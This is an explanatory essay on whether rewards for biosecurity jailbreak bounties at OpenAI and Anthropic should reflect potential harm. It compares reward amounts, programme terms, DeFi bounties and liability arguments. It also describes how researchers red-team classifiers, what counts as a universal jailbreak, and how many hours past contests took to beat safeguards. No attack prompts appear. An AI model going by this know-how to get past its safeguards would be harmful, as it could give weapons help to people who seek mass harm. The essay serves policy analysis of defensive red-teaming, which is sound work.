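# Should rewards for biosecurity jailbreaks reflect the harm they could enable?

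## What biosecurity jailbreak bounties buy and what they pay

A biosecurity jailbreak bounty is a reward that an AI company offers outside researchers for getting past the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run such programmes. In 2026 Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a single finding and OpenAI up to $50,000, and both companies set these figures in advance. Critics call them far too small for a flaw that might contribute to mass death. Defenders answer that nobody can put a dollar figure on that damage, and that a reward only has to cover the work of finding the flaw.

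### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. Developers use two main layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers apply a written list of principles about which content to allow. Anthropic built them to guard against jailbreaks that draw out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons (Anthropic, 2025).

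Either layer can fail while the other holds. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested OpenAI's current flagship model before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, with the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. An attacker who uses the product as sold therefore has to beat both the classifiers and the model, and the bounties test that combined defence.

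Jailbreaks also differ in how widely they work. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question or context, so its user has to start again after getting an answer. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as "a generalized technique that reliably elicits policy-violating responses" whatever the input, so a user who has one can keep asking questions.

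This matters more in biology than in most fields, because a weapons project would need many answers over weeks, with each failed step raising a new problem. Some evidence suggests that worrying requests arrive piecemeal. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which researchers sought Claude's help with potentially dangerous work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon, and that the threat comes from incremental, specialised help that lowers technical barriers. In one case Claude refused, and the user turned to VPNs to look for less restricted models.

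These cases support the reason for fearing a universal jailbreak. A person with a narrow jailbreak would run into refusals repeatedly over a long project, and each blocked attempt would give the company another chance to notice. But the cases don't show anyone using a universal jailbreak. They also don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, because they come from Anthropic's own monitoring and the company concedes that legitimate vaccine research often relies on the same methods.

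Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of questions to decide whether a jailbreak counts as universal. When Anthropic opened its first programme of this kind in August 2024, it said in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that a jailbreak would count if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI has used ten questions in some rounds and five in another. So the companies are paying for a method that passes a fixed test. Such a method will probably work on other questions in the same field, but the test is only a sample, and the method could still fail on the next question that a real project raised.

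### From application to payment

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to submit model safety issues through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said such issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. The exam addresses part of this objection by turning a vague weakness into something a researcher either has or hasn't demonstrated, but fixing that weakness is still a different job from patching a line of code.

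Researchers apply to take part. OpenAI asks for their name, affiliation and relevant experience, and in its 2025 rounds it also asked for a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Anthropic takes applications through an online form and reviews them on a rolling basis. Both companies then choose whom to admit. In its rounds up to April 2026, OpenAI also sent invitations to a vetted list of "red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

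Everyone admitted signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which some researchers object to. The agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants disclose that its programme exists and that they belong to it. They need the company's permission to reveal anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers, other participants' names, and any jailbreak they found, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

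Participants see the questions only after that. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of Claude with the same classifiers as its latest public model. It runs the programme through HackerOne, a firm that manages bounties for other companies, while OpenAI brings its participants onto a dedicated platform. There are good reasons to keep the questions in particular secret. A published list would show readers which knowledge the company considers most dangerous and let people tune a method to the test.

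The participant then looks for a method that works. For the full reward on GPT-5.5, OpenAI required a single prompt that, starting from a clean chat, produced successful answers to all five questions without triggering the moderation system.

Anthropic then scores the model's answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and it pays only for jailbreaks that, in its sole judgement, reveal substantial amounts of harmful information. Participants can submit reports at any time. They agree that the company may use, store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely without owing them anything further.

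The company pays for a working exploit, meaning a usable method of attack that its engineers can study and try to block. Anthropic says it also aims to check its safeguards continuously, test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and provide a single legitimate channel for reports of jailbreaks already circulating in public. A participant who spends a month on the problem and finds nothing earns nothing under the published terms, but the company still learns something from the failed attempts about how well its defences hold.

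People outside the vetted group have fewer options. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, with rewards of up to $7,500 according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit. It covers problems such as hostile text that hijacks an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from this programme and directed researchers interested in biological risk to its private campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* adds that OpenAI may still reward, case by case, a flaw that enables direct harm to users if the report includes a workable fix. OpenAI therefore advertises no reward for someone who finds a universal biological jailbreak outside the private programme. Anthropic has accepted reports of universal biological jailbreaks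 found on social media and forums since May 2025.

### The published amounts

Anthropic first offered $15,000, in 2024, for attacks on safeguards it had not yet released. It raised the reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for a round that ran until 18 May, then moved the participants to a new programme on its Claude Opus 4 model. OpenAI's first biological bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened two months later and covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same reward. The largest single increase came on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward and replaced its separate rounds with an ongoing private programme.

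| Date of notice | Company | System under test | Top reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Safeguards not yet released | Up to $15,000 | A novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as CBRN or cybersecurity |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | New classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | First single prompt to clear all ten questions |
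| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 | First single prompt to clear all ten questions without setting off moderation |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Latest Claude model and its classifiers | Up to $35,000 | Each novel universal jailbreak on biological threats |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a coding tool | $25,000 | First single prompt to clear all five questions without setting off moderation |
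| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge |

The rewards have gone up, but the task has also changed, so the amounts in the table aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's exam shrank from ten questions on biology and chemistry to five on biology. The questions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether this made the exam easier. In 2025 OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts instead of one. The April 2026 terms list no such prize, only smaller awards at the company's discretion.

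The programs also differ in how many people can win. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so several researchers with different methods could each collect. In its rounds up to April 2026, OpenAI reserved the full sum for the first success. Anyone who came second with an equally dangerous method could receive only a discretionary award, so OpenAI knew roughly the most it would have to spend. In its July 2026 notice, OpenAI offered the $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and dropped the word "first", but did not say whether it would pay several people in full.

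It is harder to establish which OpenAI models are in scope as of December 2026. The company said in July that only GPT-5.6 would count after the 27th, that the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards, and that it would tell its researchers about later changes. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI rates all three "High" for biological and chemical risk in its internal ranking of dangerous capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the flagship. The July wording suggests the programme would extend to it, but an outsider can't confirm this from the notice. Anthropic's arrangement is simpler, because the test version of Claude is updated to match the company's latest and most advanced model.

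A bounty's scope matters because safeguards do not improve steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI's safety documentation for its new models, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led the company to adjust how the models handle high-risk requests. OpenAI also rates these models High in biology. A bounty that nobody managed to claim on GPT-5.6 would be weak evidence about its successors' safeguards.

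### In what sense the rewards are flat

A flat reward is a bounty whose amount or ceiling the company fixes in advance, regardless of the damage the flaw could cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer flat rewards. OpenAI pays a set sum for a full success and discretionary sums for partial ones. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale up to its ceiling, based on how detailed and accurate the jailbreak's answers are.

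OpenAI advertises the same $50,000 reward for clearing its challenge whether the method is one that anyone could copy from a forum post or one that takes a specialist days to apply. The first is surely more dangerous, since far more people could use it.

Anthropic's scale comes a little closer to tracking harm, because a detailed and accurate answer would help an attacker more than a vague one. But the rubric, as Anthropic describes it, measures only the quality of the answers, not how many people could use the method, how likely any of them is to attempt an attack, or how many might die. Jailbreaks that reach the top of the scale also earn the same amount, even if some could enable more harm than others.

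Neither company's published terms base the reward on an estimate of expected damage. OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 without explaining the figure, beyond its general aim of strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't explain its $35,000 figure on its programme page, though it could also be read as pay for hours of skilled work.

### OpenAI's ordinary security bounty

OpenAI also pays for conventional software flaws, and those rewards do depend on how serious the flaw is. When OpenAI (2023) launched that programme, it offered $200 to $20,000 "based on the severity and impact of the reported issues". It raised the maximum to $100,000 in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

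OpenAI announced another increase on 2 November 2026, described in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the platform developers use to access its models. It still pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, and bonuses can now raise the total to about $172,000.

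The flaws that qualify are ones that let an intruder into accounts, data or functions that should be closed to them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the example of an exceptional flaw that lets an attacker read users' messages, and shows how the largest figure comes about. The base of $100,000 rises by 30% if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 15% if the report is of high quality. A further bonus goes to researchers in the top tier of a loyalty scheme, and it works out at another 15%:

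$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the $172,000 figure is OpenAI's illustration and that the company has not paid such a sum. Only the base amount in this calculation depends on severity. The bonuses reward useful reports, attention to new features and loyalty, so even OpenAI's severity-based scheme does not closely tie rewards to the damage a flaw could do.

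OpenAI's published reward of $50,000 for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions is small next to the $172,000 for an extreme software flaw, but it is well above the ordinary $30,000 base for a critical flaw. It also nearly matches the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, which Clubic reports would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses. Critics will find that similarity hard to defend if rewards should follow harm. It makes more sense if the two take similar amounts of work to find, but the published terms don't show whether they do.

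Researchers can also earn far less than the maximum reward. Punto Informatico reports that experts at the firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, though the flaw sounds much like the outlet's own example of a finding that could earn $100,000.

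## The case for tying the reward to the harm

Critics of flat rewards want harm-based rewards, meaning bounties proportional to the expected damage that reporting a jailbreak prevents. They argue that if a jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people, a company that learns of it in time has received something worth far more than $50,000 and should pay accordingly. The argument draws on complaints about the published amounts, legal writing about catastrophic AI accidents, and the example of cryptocurrency projects, some of which already set bounties as a percentage of the money at risk.

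### The complaints of 2026

When OpenAI announced its $25,000 reward for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, anonymous commenters on a technology forum harshly criticized the sum, several of them because they thought it low for a company with OpenAI's money. One claimed to have won considerably more in a similar contest run by a crypto start-up with perhaps $5–10 million in funding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites OpenAI's projection of $13 billion in revenue for 2025, or roughly $25,000 a minute. OpenAI could easily pay more, but that doesn't show that a report is worth more.

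Another commenter argued that a company that trusted its safeguards would offer a huge reward, because it would expect nobody to collect it. This argument has some merit, since a $10 million prize with a 1% chance of being claimed costs $100,000 on average. But a small prize is weak evidence that a company doubts its safeguards, because the company might think that $25,000 attracts as many capable people as it wants to admit.

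One commenter advised finders to check dark-net markets before claiming the bounty, which assumes that somebody there would buy.

These comments are evidence that the offer annoyed some people, but of little else, since nobody can check who the commenters were or whether any skilled researcher stayed away. The comments also give mixed support to harm-based rewards. Some commenters doubted that language models pose a serious biological risk at all, and objected that the bounty was bad pay for skilled work under an NDA. That objection is a reason to increase the reward, but not to tie it to harm.

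*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes higher maximum rewards for especially serious flaws, such as one that lets a model guide a person with no relevant expertise through making a CBRN weapon from start to finish. It also suggests that companies write the scaling of rewards into their responsible scaling policies, in which they commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. This seems to mean that rewards would rise as models became able to do more damage.

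But the author concedes that these gravest cases "almost certainly wouldn't apply to current models", so someone could accept the whole proposal and still think $50,000 is about right for the models of June 2026. That argument may already be weaker for newer models.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* suggested prizes of up to $1 million in a public programme where an outside body defines dangerous capabilities and pays people who can demonstrate them. For a design closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic now run, in which trusted researchers test a system by invitation, it suggested up to $100,000. The current top rewards are between a third and a half of that.

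### Harm that falls on outsiders

Economists call harm that an activity imposes on other people a negative externality. Weil (2024) applies the idea to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Developers create risks, including the risk that a system helps terrorists build a bioweapon, and other people would bear most of the resulting harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already argued that, as a result, we should expect AI companies to under-invest in preventing such harm. Rethink Priorities similarly expected market forces to prompt some spending on preventing catastrophic misuse, but less than would be best for society.

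A bounty is part of that spending. When a company decides what a report is worth, it will count the customers it might lose, damage to its reputation, its legal costs and any compensation it might owe. It has no commercial reason to count the rest of the harm. Suppose an attack would cost the world $1 trillion and the company could pay $20 billion before going bankrupt. Even if it were certain to lose in court, it would have a financial reason to value preventing the attack at only $20 billion, a fiftieth of the full cost.

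In practice the company might owe victims nothing. Weil considers negligence law the only route to compensation that is clearly available in the United States, and it requires victims to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he considers a developer that has done the standard training, red-teaming and evaluations before someone jailbreaks its model to run a massive internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The same reasoning seems to apply to a biological attack. A bounty programme might even help the company show reasonable care, and a small reward might do that nearly as well as a large one.

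Insurance could close some of the gap, since an insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would have reason to demand better safeguards. But Trout finds that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet or Microsoft could absorb a loss of that size, but many start-ups could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their survival would depend on whether investors put in more money. Both companies have grown much larger since he wrote.

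Trout concludes, to his surprise, that the risk of bankruptcy is a smaller problem for the industry than the race for market share, overconfidence among founders, and the fact that competitors share the benefits of one company's safety research. A disaster at one company would also damage every company's reputation, so each has some reason to leave prevention to the others. If he is right, even a company rich enough to pay for the harm it causes may offer too little for jailbreak reports.

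Weil's remedy is to make companies pay for the risks they create, including the ones that never materialise. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a clinical trial, where 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 victims would then receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. A company that expected such awards would have a much stronger reason to pay well for early warnings.

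Weil admits that this would be hard to implement. US courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the actual loss. The method also depends on how often near misses occur. If 1,000 smaller accidents happen for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If only ten happen, the awards would probably be too small to deter the most extreme risks.

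Other writers on AI liability are less hopeful about what lawsuits can do. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes strict but capped liability for the worst AI accidents, partly because he thinks greater liability would probably do little to increase spending on safety against rare, extreme risks. Dean Ball is more sceptical still. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that tort law does not always make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Both points count against Weil's remedy but not his diagnosis, because victims still bear any costs that the courts can't shift onto the company.

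I think this is good evidence that companies have too little reason to prevent misuse. It is weaker as an argument about bounties in particular, because a company that decided to spend more could improve its classifiers or hire full-time testers instead. It also doesn't show that the finder should receive the report's full value to the world, since people who prevent damage aren't usually paid the value of what they save.

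### What a harm-based reward would measure

Many complaints compare the reward with the damage from a successful attack. But most unreported jailbreaks would presumably never lead to an attack, so the comparison overstates what a single report prevents. A better measure of the report's value, W, is:

W = D × u × h × r

- D is the loss from a successful attack in dollars, including some value for the lives lost.
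- u is the rise in the chance of success that the jailbreak gives to a hostile person who holds it. If that person would succeed 1% of the time without it and 3% of the time with it, u is 0.02.
- h is the chance that such a person gets the jailbreak and uses it before the company fixes it, if nobody reports it.
- r is the share of that risk which the report removes.

The last three terms are fractions, so their product can be very small. If each were one in ten, W would be a thousandth of D.

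Each of them is likely to be well below one. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as answers from a model, which keeps u down. If the attacker can get the same answers from a less restricted model, u is lower still. A universal jailbreak should have a higher u than a narrow one.

For h to be high, someone with the motive and the means must obtain the method before the company's monitoring catches it or a model update breaks it. Methods that are easy to copy have a higher h.

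The value of r depends on how well the repair works and on which other jailbreaks the attacker has. Engineers may block the reported prompt but miss its close variants, or the attacker may already have another jailbreak that works just as well. If a badly defended model has dozens of working jailbreaks, fixing any one of them removes little risk, so W is low. A company that followed the formula strictly would therefore pay least for reports on its worst-defended models.

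Weil's calculation has the same form with fewer terms. His 0.2% covers everything that could go wrong when a company deploys a system, whereas a bounty report covers one weakness in it, so W for a single jailbreak should normally be much less than his $2 billion. It could still be far more than $50,000. With D at $1 trillion, W exceeds $50,000 if the product of the other three terms is more than one in 20 million, though it is unclear whether anyone can estimate them that precisely.

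### Bounties set as a share of the money at risk

The nearest working precedent comes from decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs called smart contracts hold and move people's money on a public blockchain. Anyone can read the code, and a thief who finds a flaw can sometimes take all the money within minutes. In 2021, Immunefi, a company that hosts bounties for these projects, recommended in *A DeFi Security Standard* that they pay up to 10% of the money a critical flaw puts at risk. Finding a flaw that exposed $10 million would therefore earn up to $1 million.

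Immunefi rejected paying finders for their effort. It argued that a flaw in a smart contract is an asset whose value depends on how much money it exposes. The company compared its scheme to marine salvage law, under which someone who rescues a ship in danger earns a reward related to the value of the property saved.

Immunefi also had to explain why a thief would accept $1 million when they could steal $10 million. It argued that stolen money is worth much less than it appears, because a thief has to launder it, may see it frozen, and risks prison or revenge. A bounty is legal money that the finder can spend at once. Immunefi presented 10% as a starting point to adjust with experience, and added that a project could advertise 10% as its maximum and pay 1% in cases where that was appropriate.

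The best-known payment came from Wormhole, a system for moving assets between blockchains. In early February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from it, and Fortune (2022) reported that Wormhole's developers offered the thief $10 million to return the funds and explain the exploit. On 24 February a researcher using the name satya0x reported a different flaw, and Wormhole fixed it the same day. According to Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review*, Wormhole paid satya0x $10 million, a record at the time.

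PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted* adds that the contract held $736 million and that the $10 million payment was the programme's maximum. The payment was about 1.4% of the money exposed, well short of 10%, but more than the $8.7 million Google paid across all its bounty programmes in 2021.

Projects have since offered even more. In November 2024 the exchange Uniswap advertised a reward of up to $15.5 million, according to McGrath (2024), in *Uniswap offers biggest-ever ‘bug bounty,’ promises up to $15.5 million*. Wormhole has lowered its offer, and Immunefi's *Wormhole* page, updated on 12 August 2026, lists a maximum of $1 million.

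Immunefi gives its quality badge to projects with flat rewards as well as to those that scale rewards with the funds at risk. To qualify, projects that scale must pay at least 10% of the funds at risk. They must also guarantee a minimum for critical flaws of $50,000 or a quarter of their maximum reward, whichever is lower, so that researchers report promptly instead of withholding what they find. OpenAI's highest reward for a universal biological jailbreak is therefore about the minimum a large DeFi project pays for a critical flaw.

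The security researcher samczsun doubts that this model works. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, he points out that a project can legally spend its own money on security but not its users' deposits, so its budget for rewards doesn't grow with the deposits at risk. He also argues that a researcher who finds a flaw in a growing project has an incentive to wait until the deposits, and with them the reward, increase. He would rather see projects spend the money on repeated audits, which pay skilled people to look for flaws whether or not they find any.

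### When the loss is lives

The formula shows why a percentage can work in DeFi. Someone who holds an exploit for a smart contract can often take the money, so u is close to one. Thieves search the public code constantly, and Immunefi assumed that a flaw one person has found is probably known to others, so h is high. Wormhole's same-day repair suggests that r is also close to one. W is then not far below D, and anyone can see D on the blockchain, so a project can pay a percentage of the money exposed without estimating anything else.

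None of this holds for a biosecurity jailbreak. No ledger shows how many people an attack would kill, and the other three terms are smaller and harder to observe. If a company paid 10% of D, it would pay $100 billion for a report of a flaw that might have led to a trillion-dollar attack but very probably wouldn't have. It could pay 10% of W instead, but only if it could estimate W.

Immunefi's argument about temptation doesn't carry over easily to biosecurity either. A DeFi researcher can steal the money, so the bounty has to compete with theft. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak can't make money directly from the harm it could enable, so the bounty has no competing offer unless they find a buyer.

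Wormhole's rules suggest that an attacker's potential profit matters a great deal. In an earlier version of its terms, Immunefi's *Wormhole*, rewards for critical flaws could reach 10% of the money an attacker could extract, but only 1% of the value at stake if the flaw would lock funds up indefinitely. Depositors lose their money either way, but a thief can keep what he extracts, so Wormhole seems to have been paying at least as much to remove the temptation to steal as to prevent the harm. By that logic, a jailbreak that could enable a biological attack belongs at the 1% rate, because such an attack is purely destructive.

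However, the incentive to wait could carry over from DeFi. If companies raised their rewards as their models became more dangerous, researchers would have a reason to hold back a jailbreak that seemed likely to work on the next model. The risk that somebody else reports it first would limit this, as it does there, and so would a decent minimum payment.

Someone would also have to fund these rewards. Immunefi suggested that projects ask their users to approve a large bounty in advance, which makes sense because the report would save those users' own money. A biosecurity report mostly protects people who are not the company's customers, and nobody can ask them one by one. A government could pay on their behalf, and Rethink Priorities preferred a programme in which an outside body, possibly a government, sets the standard. The reward would then no longer depend on what the company stood to lose.

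## The case for a fixed reward based on the work of finding the flaw

Defenders of flat rewards think companies should pay for jailbreak reports the way homeowners pay electricians, who charge for their work even when the wiring they replace might have burned the house down. They think a company should offer enough to get skilled people looking for flaws, and that it can work out the sum from how long the search takes. The company then doesn't have to estimate the damage a report prevents, but it still needs a good estimate of the search time, and the published figures vary widely.

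### Anthropic's $520 an hour

Anthropic set out this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a sliding scale of bounties from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic supposed that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak:

$26,000 ÷ 50 hours = $520 an hour

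The same 50 hours of work would earn $700 an hour at Anthropic's 2026 maximum of $35,000, and $1,000 an hour at OpenAI's $50,000. Those are generous rates even for specialists, although the 50 hours used to calculate the OpenAI rate come from work on another company's safeguards.

The 50-hour figure is the weak part of the calculation. It matches the average for four successful entrants in a public contest, who attacked an older set of classifiers and asked about chemical weapons, not biological ones. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests.

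### The February 2025 challenge

The contest ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that entrants tried to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions and received automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. A real attacker would have no such feedback and could test an answer only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them.

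Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic decided that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, partly because he had to feed the model pieces of the final answer. The other two did not meet its criteria. Each of the four spent at least an estimated 33 hours on the task.

The contest opened without a cash prize. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes. Anthropic then chose to pay the other two entrants who had passed all eight questions as well, which brought the total to $55,000.

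The number of participants is less clear. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives it as 339, and Anthropic also wrote that 339 "jailbreakers" attempted the challenge. But the chart in the same post shows 339 people passing the first question, and Anthropic described the number that way again in May. It is more likely that 339 is the number who passed, since it would be odd if every entrant had. The number who tried and failed the first question is unknown.

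### How a prize differs from a wage

If 339 people had shared the $55,000 equally, each would have received about $162. That is an upper limit on the average, because anyone who failed the first question also earned nothing. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 3,700 hours, so the $55,000 works out to roughly $15 an hour.

The four successful entrants did much better, earning $275 an hour for about 200 hours of work, an average of 50 hours each. The other entrants worked the remaining 3,500 hours and earned nothing.

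Anthropic's $520 is therefore what an hour is worth to someone who succeeds. An employee gets paid for the unsuccessful hours too. A prize has to be larger than a wage to be equally attractive, and how much larger depends on the odds:

reward needed = hourly rate × hours of work ÷ chance of success

A researcher who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere and expects to spend 50 hours on the search would give up $7,500 of income. If she had a one in five chance of finding a flaw, she would need a prize of $37,500 to break even, slightly more than Anthropic offers. With a one in ten chance she would need $75,000, more than either company offers.

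Few people who try this kind of work are paid for it. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, gives figures for one leading bounty platform in her 2019 slides, *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder*. More than 300,000 people had signed up, about one in ten had found something to report, and a little over a quarter of those had been paid. About 100 people had earned $100,000 or more.

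Defenders of the current amounts can answer that many people don't treat finding jailbreaks as paid work. Some of the February entrants may have started before there was any prize, and Moussouris argues that hackers have mixed motives that change over time. Charging the company for every hour a curious amateur spent on a public puzzle would exaggerate the cost of finding a jailbreak. But the programmes now admit people by invitation or application and are aimed at specialists, who are more likely to have well-paid alternatives.

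### Newer measurements of the time needed

Later tests have produced very different numbers of hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations of Anthropic's safeguards using bounty hunters and eight questions on CBRN weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

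The hunters found four universal jailbreaks in the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. The next system judged each answer together with its question, and they found one universal jailbreak there after 100 hours. They found none in the two later systems, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the last one.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models using its own experts, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak method against the first system, and more than seven hours to develop a new one against the second. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives a similar figure of five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful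 content.

The table applies the top rewards of 2026 to these times.

| Source | Safeguards tested | Hours per success | Hourly pay at $35,000 | Hourly pay at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers in the February 2025 challenge | 50 on average | $700 | $1,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Oldest of the four systems | 27 on average | $1,296 | $1,852 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Second system | 100 (one case) | $350 | $500 |
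| Cunningham and colleagues | Final system | None found in 1,736 hours | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | Better defended of two unnamed systems | Just over 7 | Just under $5,000 | Just under $7,100 |

These tests used different people, questions and standards of success, so the table can't show a trend from top to bottom. Comparisons within each study are more useful. In both studies, the newer safeguards took longer to beat.

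Even so, the evidence on Anthropic's final system is thin. Cunningham and colleagues also counted high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 198,000 on the final one. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four such flaws on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the third system after the bounty hunters had found none, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

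If jailbreaks are getting harder to find, an effort-based reward has to rise. Keeping the rate at $520 an hour for 100 hours of work would require a reward of $52,000, which is about what OpenAI offers and about 50% more than Anthropic offers. The reward also has to rise if the odds of success fall. If the researcher in the earlier example now needs 100 hours and has only a one in ten chance of success, her break-even prize rises from $37,500 to $150,000. So someone could fully accept the case for paying by effort and still think the current rewards are too low.

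The institute's figures suggest the opposite. An expert who can finish in a day or two would be well paid by a $35,000 reward, even with a low chance of winning it. The size of an effort-based reward depends on whose effort the company uses to set it, and a company that wants a wide range of people to search will have to pay its fastest finders far more than they need.

If automated tools cut the search from 100 hours to ten, the effort-based reward would also fall by 90%. Yet the flaw would be more dangerous than before, because attackers could use the same tools. The time a search takes is a reasonable guide to what a finder will accept, but it is a poor measure of how much the company needs the report.

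### The difference between value and price

Defenders also have an argument that applies however many hours the work takes. The price a buyer and seller agree on for a report can be much lower than the report's value, which is the most it would be worth paying. Suppose a researcher would do the work for $20,000 and her report prevents $5 million of expected damage. Any price between those sums leaves both sides better off, and if she has no other buyer, she will probably end up near the bottom of the range.

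Anthropic reasons about its bounty in roughly this way. It said it might raise payments if too few testers took part, or if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more than it was paying, and that it would look for black-market sales as a sign of their higher value. Both conditions test whether the offer is good enough for the people who might accept it, without requiring an estimate of the harm. Anthropic says nobody can yet base such an estimate on solid statistics.

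The value of a report still determines how much searching is worth paying for. If each report costs $50,000 and prevents $5 million of damage, a company should buy many more reports, but it needn't pay more for each one. Critics could be right that companies spend too little on finding jailbreaks, even if defenders are right that $50,000 is a fair price for a report.

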